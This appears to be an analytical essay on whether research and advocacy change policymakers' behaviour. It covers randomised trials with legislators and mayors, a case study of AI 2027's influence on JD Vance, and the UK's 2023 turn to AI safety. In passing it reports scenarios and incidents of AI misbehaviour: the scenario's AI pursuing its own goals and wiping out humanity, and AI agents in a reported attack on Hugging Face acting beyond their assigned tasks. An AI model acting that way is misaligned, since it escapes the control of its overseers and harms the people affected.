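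A trial like this measures an average effect. It may show that a briefing changed one decision in ten, but it can't show which ones. It also measures only the outcomes the researchers chose, and some of those come long before any decision.

### Emails about AI

The trial closest to AI safety advocacy took place in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the US and China. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

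Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of those who received a story would have. Factual emails did about as well as stories. Messages about social and ethical problems worked as well as messages about economics and geopolitics, regardless of the legislator's party.

This trial measured only engagement. Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on the fact sheet or story and recorded whether legislators registered for or attended a webinar. They call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information", but a click shows only interest. Engagement was significantly higher among legislators whose states had passed no AI laws so far, so a high click rate may partly reflect a state's lack of AI legislation.

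Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change* that emails can also attract attention on more contested subjects, although common advocacy techniques did not improve engagement. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an official to open a report, but it is still evidence about only the earliest stage of influence.

### Mayors and tax reminders

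*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tracked whether officials who were shown research went on to adopt the policy it supported. The main trial covered 1,818 Brazilian mayors who came to a training convention in late 2016, shortly before their terms began. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what such letters should say, reported how much they had increased payment in earlier randomised trials, and handed out a short brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended.

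Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group each town was in telephoned the mayors and their tax officials. They reached at least one person in 81% of the towns. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said that their town sent reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 21 points, so the effect could be large or almost zero.

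Mayors who choose to attend a session on tax may be keener on collecting it, which would bias a comparison of attendees with non-attendees. Hjort and colleagues avoided this by comparing all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then scaling up the difference to account for invited mayors who stayed away. Before scaling, the invitation raised the use of reminders by only about 4 percentage points.

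Two other results make it more believable that the session was responsible. The session had no effect on whether towns bought supplies through online platforms, a practice the presenter had not discussed. Tax officials in the invited mayors' towns also gave more accurate estimates of how well reminders work, which suggests that the mayors passed on what they had heard. But Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked just as well.

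A separate experiment with 764 municipal officials tested how evidence affects beliefs. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town, and then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

The tax reminder trial also provides a rare way to check claims that research caused a policy change. If the mayors who attended the session would otherwise have used reminders at the same rate as the control group, then about 42% of their towns were using reminders at the follow-up, and the session was responsible in about a quarter of those towns. In the rest, the mayor heard the research and the town followed its recommendation, but would have done so anyway. An observer who credited the session in every town that used reminders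 would be wrong about three quarters of the time, even though the session did increase their use.

### Researchers for congressional offices

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested a much more intensive kind of help in the US Congress. They randomly divided 96 offices into two groups. For one group, trained staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers in that field, who could also write briefs or comment on draft bills. The control group received publicly available research materials.

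Over the next six months the 96 offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation, including 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Compared with the control group, 23.3% more of the matched offices introduced at least one child and family bill with research language, and about 21% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill, and they had not differed in the six months before the trial. So the programme seems to have changed what offices put in their bills.

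The change may have been small, because a bill could qualify by citing a study, reporting a statistic, or calling for new research, which is easy to add. The trial also did not measure whether any bill passed or whether the research had improved it.

Crowley and colleagues also surveyed the offices' staff. Staff in the matched offices rated research about 7% more valuable for understanding issues, which is the conceptual use that Weiss considered most common. They did not rate it more valuable for making specific decisions or for defending positions they already held. This fits Weiss's account, but only one of the three comparisons showed a difference (p = 0.04), and the survey measured what staff said they valued after several months of free help.

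### Briefings from lobbyists

Most AI safety advocates want officials to support a particular bill, not just to appreciate research more. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether information from a lobbyist makes legislators more likely to give such support. They ran four trials with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first trial they recorded which legislators cosponsored a bill, and in the other three they counted tweets supporting a programme.

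| Trial | Legislators | How the lobbyist sent the information | Support in the control group | Support in the lobbied group | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 81 | Meeting in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Higher education funding, 2016 | 210 | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Higher education funding, 2017 | 206 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
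| Student aid, 2018 | 196 | Email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the first trial, the lobbyist, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so lack of contact does not explain the result. In the second and third trials, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research only to some, so those trials show that adding a page of research to the request had no detectable effect.

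In the first trial, a third group of legislators received the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff. They supported 26.7% of the bills, against 16.3% in the control group, and Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust information more when it does not come from a lobbyist. The trial itself is weak support for this because, by chance, the staffer had briefed legislators unusually often on two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect.

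An earlier trial makes the conclusion more plausible. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus. He briefed each legislator on four bills, which he picked at random from 16. Camp and colleagues report that staff briefings in the same legislature, a year before their own trial, raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points. The average bill had the support of nearly 10% of members.

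The failed lobbying is weak evidence about the most important targets. In the second trial, the researchers left out a handful of party leaders because the lobbyist was unwilling to leave contact with them to chance. In the fourth, they left out leaders and the holders of key committee posts. All four trials also began after the bills were drafted. A lobbyist might persuade a committee chair to put a clause in a draft and still be unable to win over the chair's colleagues six months later.

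### What cities did with their own results

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. In a typical trial, a city sent some residents a reworded letter about an unpaid fine or bill and counted how many paid. A city ought to find this evidence easier to act on than a lobbyist's, because the city gathered it by testing letters to its own residents.

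This study of adoption is observational. The cities randomised which residents received a letter, but good results and easily changed letters were not randomly assigned to cities, so differences in adoption between cities could have other explanations.

Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked each city department what it was then sending. Cities had adopted the new version in only 27% of cases, and the trial results made little difference. Adoption was 30% when the new version had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% both when the effect was positive but not significant and when the estimated effect was negative. Because cities adopted letters that seemed to do harm almost as often as letters that seemed to help, most of the adoptions were probably not a response to the evidence.

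Whether the city already had a letter to change mattered much more. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 trials that modified an existing communication (67%), and in 6 of the 52 where the communication was new (12%). The gap was 55 percentage points, while academics and practitioners had forecast about 11.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. An existing letter already has staff and a routine for sending it, so changing the words takes little effort. For a new letter to continue after its trial, somebody has to make sending it part of their job, and usually nobody did. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful letter, they rated having decision-makers treat it as a priority most helpful and stronger evidence among the least helpful.

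### Why the results differ

These studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate a cause, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

Cost and controversy surely matter. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, while one of the veterans' bills would have reduced state revenue and the other would have annoyed business groups. But a low cost can't be enough by itself, because the American cities' letters were also cheap and uncontroversial and the cities mostly stopped sending them, and a tweet takes a legislator almost no money or effort.

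In Brazil, changing one mayor's mind could change a policy because a mayor can order the letters without anyone else's approval. The lobbying did not fail for lack of this power, since a legislator can cosponsor a bill or post a tweet without permission. The lack of it would have mattered more if the lobbying had succeeded, because passing a bill takes other legislators' votes. If a briefing raised support by 4 percentage points among all the members of a 100-seat chamber, it would win about four extra supporters, enough to pass a bill that was three votes short but not one that was 20 short.

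Fit with officials' existing work seems to best explain why the results differed. The congressional offices told the programme what they needed to know for bills on a subject they already covered, and the Brazilian mayors were about to take over budgets that depended partly on local taxes. The lobbyists arrived with their own requests about finished proposals. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found weak evidence of the same pattern. In one of their models, the session persuaded about 42% of attending mayors to adopt the recommended wording if their towns already sent a letter, and about 3% otherwise. However, the first figure has a standard error of 21 percentage points, and a model without this difference fits the data about as well.

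Who sends advice can affect whether officials adopt it, even when the advice seems to have little to do with ideology. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues ran a trial in Spain in which think tanks and newspapers of opposing ideologies, along with a foreign university, gave local politicians the same advice. According to Fundación la Caixa, the trial covered 5,678 municipalities, and the advice was to improve the town's Wikipedia page to attract tourists. Adoption rose by 65% relative to an uninformed control group when the sender shared the politicians' ideology, but did not rise when the sender had the opposing ideology.

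### What carries over to AI policy

The finding that officials can learn from research probably applies to AI too. Many officials will look at research if someone makes it easy, and on average they revise their beliefs. An advocate's claim that a briefing improved an official's understanding of AI is believable, even without direct evidence.

The 10-point effect on tax reminders should not carry over to compulsory audits of AI models. Audits would impose costs on companies with the money and motive to resist, whereas nobody at the Brazilian convention was campaigning against reminder letters. Requiring audits would also take a national law, which needs far more than one official's consent. Legislators who hear from AI safety groups also hear from the companies, so a briefing might only stop an official's support from falling. Comparing only her position before and after the briefing would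 not reveal that effect.

AI safety advocates also offer a different kind of evidence, mostly forecasts, tests of what models can do, and arguments about dangers that have not yet occurred. Hjort and colleagues could tell mayors how much reminder letters had increased tax payments in several randomised trials. The Brazilian officials gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but a scenario such as *AI 2027* has no sample size, and Hjort's experiments do not show how much officials learn from one.

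The Spanish result may apply more strongly to AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which Daniel Schiff co-wrote, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan and asks whether that will last. If it doesn't, whether a given report changes policy could depend on whether it comes from a conservative or a progressive group. An evaluator would then have to give the group part of the credit for any change.

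The lesson about existing routines is also likely to be useful, though the evidence for it is observational. Asking a federal testing centre to add a test to those it already runs is like changing the wording of an existing letter, while creating a new regulator is more like starting a new letter.

Advocates can reasonably reply to the null results that an average can hide a rare success. If a campaign briefs 500 officials and one of them writes an important law because of the briefing, the average effect is 0.2 percentage points. None of these trials could have detected an effect that small, but the law might still justify the whole campaign. An advocate who makes this argument can no longer rely on the average as evidence, and needs to show by process tracing that the briefing led to the law.

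As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned legislators to receive research on catastrophic AI risk and then measured what they did. The campaign group ControlAI has briefed British lawmakers on extinction risk, but it did not randomise whom it briefed. DellaVigna and colleagues list a 2022 experiment by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen that trained Pakistani deputy ministers in AI, with a sample of 301. It measured support for using AI in policy, not support for restricting AI.

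The most relevant recent trial tested the public rather than officials. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Legislators might react differently, since they have staff to check claims and voters to answer to.

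A trial on legislators would be feasible but would have to be large. If 2% of legislators would cosponsor an AI safety bill without being sent research, researchers would need about 1,100 legislators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. No state legislature has that many members, so researchers would have to combine similar bills from many states. Schiff and Schiff emailed more than three times the required total in 2021, and a repeat of their trial could follow the legislators it emailed for another year to see who sponsored a bill.

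## The US vice president and the AI 2027 scenario

Nobody appears to have run a trial of how reading a scenario affects officials. The best-known case is US Vice President JD Vance's reading of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, and within seven weeks Vance had told an interviewer that he had read it. His record over the following year and a half makes it possible to check whether he then acted differently.

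### A forecast with two endings

*AI 2027* is a story about the next few years of AI, told a few months at a time. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, while a Chinese rival steals one of its models and stays close behind. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest system is pursuing its own goals. In the "race" ending, the people in charge keep using the system because they fear losing to China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop using it, bring in outside experts, concentrate computing power in one project and train safer systems.

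Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Eli Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

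Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. They say they finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. Some readers doubt that a story with a good ending and a bad ending can avoid recommending anything, particularly when the website links to the good one with a green button and the bad one with a red button. They think a White House official who read it would have a fairly clear idea of what to do.

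On Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, a work reaches adoption when a governing body takes up one of its recommendations. A pure forecast makes no recommendations, so it would be unfair to mark *AI 2027* down because no law contains proposals from it. A fairer test is whether reading it changed how an official understood the risks of AI, or how much time and effort the official then gave to them.

### What Vance said

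Vance talked about the scenario with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. Douthat published the interview as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) on 21 May. Six days earlier he had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo.

The notes to the Vance episode of the podcast *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* list a passage called "What worries Vance about AI". Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist. For his last question about AI, he asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way, though not yet like Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator*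 films.

Vance said he didn't know, partly because of the arms race. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then, he said, find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance had probably read AI 2027, since he identified it by its author and had nothing obvious to gain from pretending. But Douthat moved on before Vance had to describe the argument, which would have been better evidence of cognition, the second stage of the ladder. Vance could have read the whole text closely or only skimmed the opening pages.

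### Whether the answer was a success

People who follow AI policy disagreed about the exchange almost immediately. Optimists thought it was a remarkable achievement for one piece of writing. American officials had spent more than a decade treating every new technology as a contest with China, and most thought of AI as an ordinary technology, like drones. But the vice president did not dismiss a pause outright, and he seemed to have some grasp of the danger that people could lose control of AI.

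Douthat brought up the pause, and answering "I don't know" to a direct question about a hypothetical emergency committed Vance to very little, although the optimists are right that he could have said no. His answer also differs less from his earlier statements than it seems to. In February 2025 he had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, but he was giving a prepared speech to foreign governments. With Douthat, he was in an unscripted conversation with a journalist whose previous guest had just predicted catastrophe. Vance might have given Douthat the same answer in January.

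A remark from the Paris trip offers a better comparison. Sunil recalls in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) that Vance compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, calling both "weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands". On this view the danger comes from whoever holds the weapon. The central idea of *AI 2027* is that AI could have aims of its own, which would make it dangerous in anybody's hands. If Vance had absorbed this idea, it would probably show in his answer about a pause. He accepted Douthat's premise of an AI getting out of control, which may be some evidence that he had. But he went on to express fear of an AI that answers to Beijing, which is again a concern about who controls the technology.

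A harsher critic concluded that the scenario had failed completely with Vance, who had learned from it that a pause means losing to China. The critic blamed the text, where much of the plot concerns the race with a Chinese company. The Chinese AI is always misaligned and only the American one has a chance of being safe, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same project. Someone who agreed with this critic added that if advocates ask policymakers to choose between pausing and beating China, they will choose beating China every time.

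That last point may be good advice, but the evidence that *AI 2027* taught Vance to worry about China is poor. He had been worrying about it for years. In *vance on china econ and ai*, a profile from the 2024 election campaign, Welch found that Vance probably wanted American strength more than anything else. Welch quoted him arguing that Europe had weakened itself and empowered China and Russia by giving up industry for green energy. A pause in AI development would similarly hold a Western country back while its rivals carry on. Douthat also mentioned the arms race in his question and said that Vance had already described it, so the scenario isn't needed to explain Vance's answer.

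In the race ending of AI 2027, the leaders keep a dangerous system running because China is close behind, and everybody dies. Vance gave the same reason without mentioning that outcome. Perhaps he thought the ending implausible, or remembered the Chinese spies better than the argument about alignment. Either way, it is hard to see his answer as evidence that the text changed his mind.

The optimists and the critic both assumed that reading *AI 2027* had affected Vance. A more cautious commentator argued that getting the vice president to engage with the work was impressive, but still a long way from changing the administration's actions or priorities. This view fits the interview best, since there is no mention in it of an instruction, a meeting or a plan. The commentator wanted Kokotajlo's team to do less research, hold more meetings with 100 to 1,000 of the most important people, and write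 draft laws and short memos that answered officials' objections. The trials in the previous section give this advice mixed support. Tailored help changed what congressional offices put in their bills, but Camp and colleagues detected no effect from lobbyists who arrived with a request.

### The call about Mythos

The cautious view was a judgement about the middle of 2025, and Vance might have acted later. He had a chance that same year, when White House advisers were pressing Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws. Vance acted as a go-between for the moratorium's supporters and the Trump allies who were fighting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026), by Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews. An official alarmed by *AI 2027* might have been expected to side with the opponents, although a vice president has little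 freedom to oppose his own White House.

Vance's actions in spring 2026 look like much stronger evidence of the scenario's influence. The AI company Anthropic had developed a model called Mythos, which was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. According to Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, Vance held a call in April with the heads of the biggest AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. He was alarmed that models like Mythos could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments were not equipped to handle, and he told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

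The call helped set off a wider response. Officials asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House began considering an executive order on overseeing the most advanced models. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, welcomed "a fundamental shift" in how the government saw its role. Someone who knew only that Vance had read *AI 2027* in 2025 and called the heads of the AI companies in 2026 might infer that the scenario had prompted the call.

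The Journal's reporters instead say that a White House briefing "played a role in sparking" Vance's concern. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* also traces his growing alarm to a briefing on Mythos, but it adds little because it relies on other outlets' reporting. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that a call with most of the same executives took place a week before the release. If this was the same call, Vance was reacting to what officials already knew about the model, not to the public excitement that followed.

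His remarks also fit the briefing better. He described attacks on banks and water plants, not AI systems that deceive their developers or seize power. This evidence is imperfect, because the AI systems in *AI 2027* also become skilled hackers. But someone could worry about a small town's water supply without having heard of the scenario.

Other officials acted similarly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were also on the call, and Bessent separately warned bank executives about Mythos. Neither seems to have publicly mentioned reading *AI 2027*, so the more likely cause is that all three men had just learned what Mythos could do.

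It was also not unusual for Vance to make the call. He was already an intermediary between technology companies and the administration, and had helped negotiate the deal over TikTok's American business. If AI 2027 had never been published, the briefing would still have taken place, and Vance would very probably still have made the call.

The evidence cannot rule out a weaker claim, that Vance may have taken a briefing about a hacking model more seriously because he had read a vivid story about AI research running out of control. Weiss described this kind of slow, conceptual influence. It would have left few traces, but there may be some. If Vance had asked his briefers whether Mythos might act against Anthropic's wishes, while Bessent asked only about banks, the difference would be good evidence of such influence.

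### A real request to slow down

Vance's other stated worries about AI have little to do with those in the scenario. In May 2026 he told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", according to *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026). In a podcast interview released around the start of September, he said that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model had made him very uncomfortable, and that asking an AI for marital advice was "kind of satanic".

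Vance is a Catholic, and his church seems a more likely source for these views than AI 2027, a forecast about automated research. In June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and Vance told the graduates nearly the same thing two years later.

Douthat's hypothetical question became a practical one in September 2026, when Amodei published a long essay arguing that the industry must slow down to give companies and governments time to find and reduce the dangers. Altman wrote that people could "lose control of the future to AI". The heads of two leading companies were now describing roughly the problem in *AI 2027*, and Amodei was asking for roughly the remedy in its slowdown ending.

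Reporters asked Vance about it on 14 September. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that, when discussing the calls for a pause, he called the matter a concern but wanted to "regulate smartly". He then talked about China's long-term AI race against the United States and the need to stay ahead. Sunil adds that Vance did not think Americans "should be scared of anything".

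Some headlines reported that the vice president rejected a slowdown, which slightly overstates what he said. He didn't endorse one, but he left room for rules that Congress and the administration could agree on. Still, his answer resembled the one he gave Douthat sixteen months earlier. In both, he expressed some concern about the risks, then gave the race with China as the reason for caution about a pause. The main addition was his suspicion of the companies.

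That suspicion is also older than *AI 2027*. As a senator in July 2024, Vance said at a hearing that when technology bosses warned Congress about AI, he worried that any resulting rules would protect the companies already in the lead. In Paris he advised governments to ask whether safety rules requested by a large incumbent would benefit the public or the incumbent. Anyone who had heard those statements could have predicted the "Trojan horse" remark fairly well.

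There are also political explanations. President Trump called the concerns about AI a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" on the same day (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026), and his vice president could hardly have called for a pause that afternoon. Vance soon criticised AI developers for building a "Frankenstein" and then demanding regulation (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). In an opinion column, *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) regards his half-sceptical manner as an act, and as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. This is a guess about motive, but a reasonable one, since Vance has an obvious interest in sounding wary of AI companies without breaking with a president who supports them.

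"Frankenstein" suggests a creation that escapes its maker, so it is closer to *AI 2027* than Lafayette's sword was. But it is very weak evidence of influence, because people have been comparing frightening technologies to Frankenstein for two centuries. A reference to OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, would have been much stronger evidence.

A vice president owes his president loyalty, which makes Vance's public statements weaker evidence both for and against the scenario's influence on him. He might have said exactly the same things in September even if he privately thought the scenario was right. His statements show that he was not using the text to persuade anyone in public, but not whether it affected his private opinions.

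By October he sounded, if anything, less worried than in April. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), reported that he had compared the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it with governments' response to COVID-19. As he is a Republican, he presumably meant this as criticism. His alarm on the April call therefore doesn't look like the start of a steady shift in his priorities.

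Two days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy. Vance is a member, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. His membership does not prove that he now gives AI a great deal of his time, because Trump chose the members and Vance is not in charge. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads.

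Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). One of the group's tasks is to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). A vice president who had spent two years as a go-between would be an obvious choice for that task, regardless of what he had read.

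### The cost of a date in the title

Vance was not the only person in the administration who knew of *AI 2027*, and being read can also harm a work. In November 2025, after its authors had moved their expected dates back, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan complained about the name. He argued that if a text called *AI 2027* had become a forecast for 2030 within months, its authors should rebrand it, or at least make a correction bigger than a footnote.

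On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note near the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when companies would build AI that could match people at most tasks. When they published, their modal (single most likely) year was 2027, and their medians, the years by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, were somewhat later.

The mode and the median of a forecast can easily differ. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival in 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and the remaining 45% to some later year or never. If no other year is as likely as 2027, then 2027 is the mode. But the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and it does not pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. A scenario set in 2027 would describe this forecaster's most likely year, although she would still think the date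 was probably wrong.

Krishnan was somewhat unfair to the forecast, but he had a good point about the title. Officials are more likely to see the year on the cover than to read a footnote about medians. The precise date made *AI 2027* memorable, but it also gave sceptics an easy way to dismiss it, even though the argument that advanced AI might deceive its developers doesn't depend on the year. The urgency does, so a busy government has a reason to wait if the forecast seems to slip.

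Krishnan's complaint also shows why counting engagement can mislead. He knew *AI 2027* well enough to judge it by its dates, so a list of every official who had discussed it would include him. His colleague David Sacks, who led the White House's hands-off approach, was no more receptive to the general idea. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews report that when Mythos appeared, Sacks said people were treating it "like some existential threat" and that he did not think it was one. If a text makes one official slightly more worried and gives two others something to argue against, it could have no overall effect on the administration.

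### Kokotajlo in the Senate

Kokotajlo himself later testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, chaired by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, on 30 September 2026. He published the text of his five-minute talk in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

His main warning, like that of *AI 2027*, was about the automation of AI research. He said Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to achieve this, and he put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. He also cited a recent attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of about a thousand AI agents, and told the senators that the agents had known this was outside their assigned tasks.

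Unlike the scenario, the testimony contained recommendations. Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency from the industry, and complained that METR, an independent evaluator, had investigated only one of several such incidents and had been given six days on the premises. He also wanted the government to move computing power away from the race to automate research. He said recent estimates showed Anthropic and OpenAI each spending about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%, a reduction of about four fifths.

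A Senate hearing counts as engagement. The senators met the author and heard his argument, so his ideas reached the stage of reception and, for those who paid attention, cognition. The hearing could also count as effort, a higher stage, since a chairman who calls a witness may be using him to persuade colleagues. But Hawley was already interested in the subject. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced AI models in September 2023, a year and a half before *AI 2027* came out. If Hawley used the testimony to support a position he already held, this was symbolic use, although it may still have informed the other senators.

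*AI 2027* surely made Kokotajlo better known, so it probably helped him get invited to speak to the subcommittee, but nobody outside the subcommittee's staff can say how much. He didn't mention the scenario in his talk, and he introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned in order to speak freely. The New York Times had already written about him in June 2024, and Time magazine had put him on its list of influential people in AI that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, a senator looking for a critic of the AI companies might have invited him even without the scenario.

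The influence of Kokotajlo's testimony will be easier to trace than that of the scenario. A transparency law would be very weak evidence of his influence, but a limit on the share of computing power that a company may use for AI research is a much more unusual proposal. If a bill includes such a limit, particularly one set at 10%, and nobody had proposed it before him, his testimony probably influenced the drafters.

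### How much credit the scenario deserves

*AI 2027* very probably reached cognition with Vance. It may also have reached reference, a change in his perspective, but the interview is weak evidence of that, and he already had the concerns he has returned to since, the race with China and the motives of large companies. Between the interview and early October 2026, he does not appear to have publicly cited the scenario as a reason for anything he did. The Mythos briefing explains his call to the companies much better, so the scenario probably deserves almost no credit for it.

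Evidence from inside his office could change this. The most valuable evidence would be a spring 2025 request for a briefing on loss of control, because *AI 2027* had just come out and Mythos did not yet exist. An aide who joined that spring to work on the subject, or a diary showing meetings about it before the Mythos briefing, would also suggest a change of priorities that is missing from the public record.

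## The 2023 open letters and the British government's turn to AI safety

Advocates can make a stronger case that they influenced the British government in 2023 than that they influenced Vance, who read a warning about AI and did little that anyone can trace to it. Three public warnings drew wide attention between March and May of that year. By early November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had hosted a global summit on AI safety and created a government body to test the most powerful models.

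The first warning was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, wrote in the Financial Times article *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) that what he had seen worried him.

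The third warning was a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

### What the dates rule out

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government promises a taskforce on foundation models |
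| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | The government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 13 April | Hogarth's essay appears |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit |
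| 18 June | The government appoints Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park |

The UK government (2023) promised the taskforce before any of the three warnings appeared, in the *Integrated Review Refresh*, a paper on foreign and defence policy published nine days before the date on the pause letter. The paper cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard as evidence of what foundation models (large, general-purpose AI systems) could do. The taskforce was to advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in such models, and the passage about it did not mention safety. Industry had been asking for something similar. Tech Monitor reported that Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and needed national investment in large language models.

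The white paper (UK government, 2023) shows what the government thought before the warnings could have had much effect. It came out on 29 March (Ropes & Gray, *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving?*), the same day that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed the pause letter (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). In the white paper's foreword, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan wrote about public services, jobs and becoming a "science and technology superpower". The paper favoured light regulation and classed existential risk as high impact and low probability.

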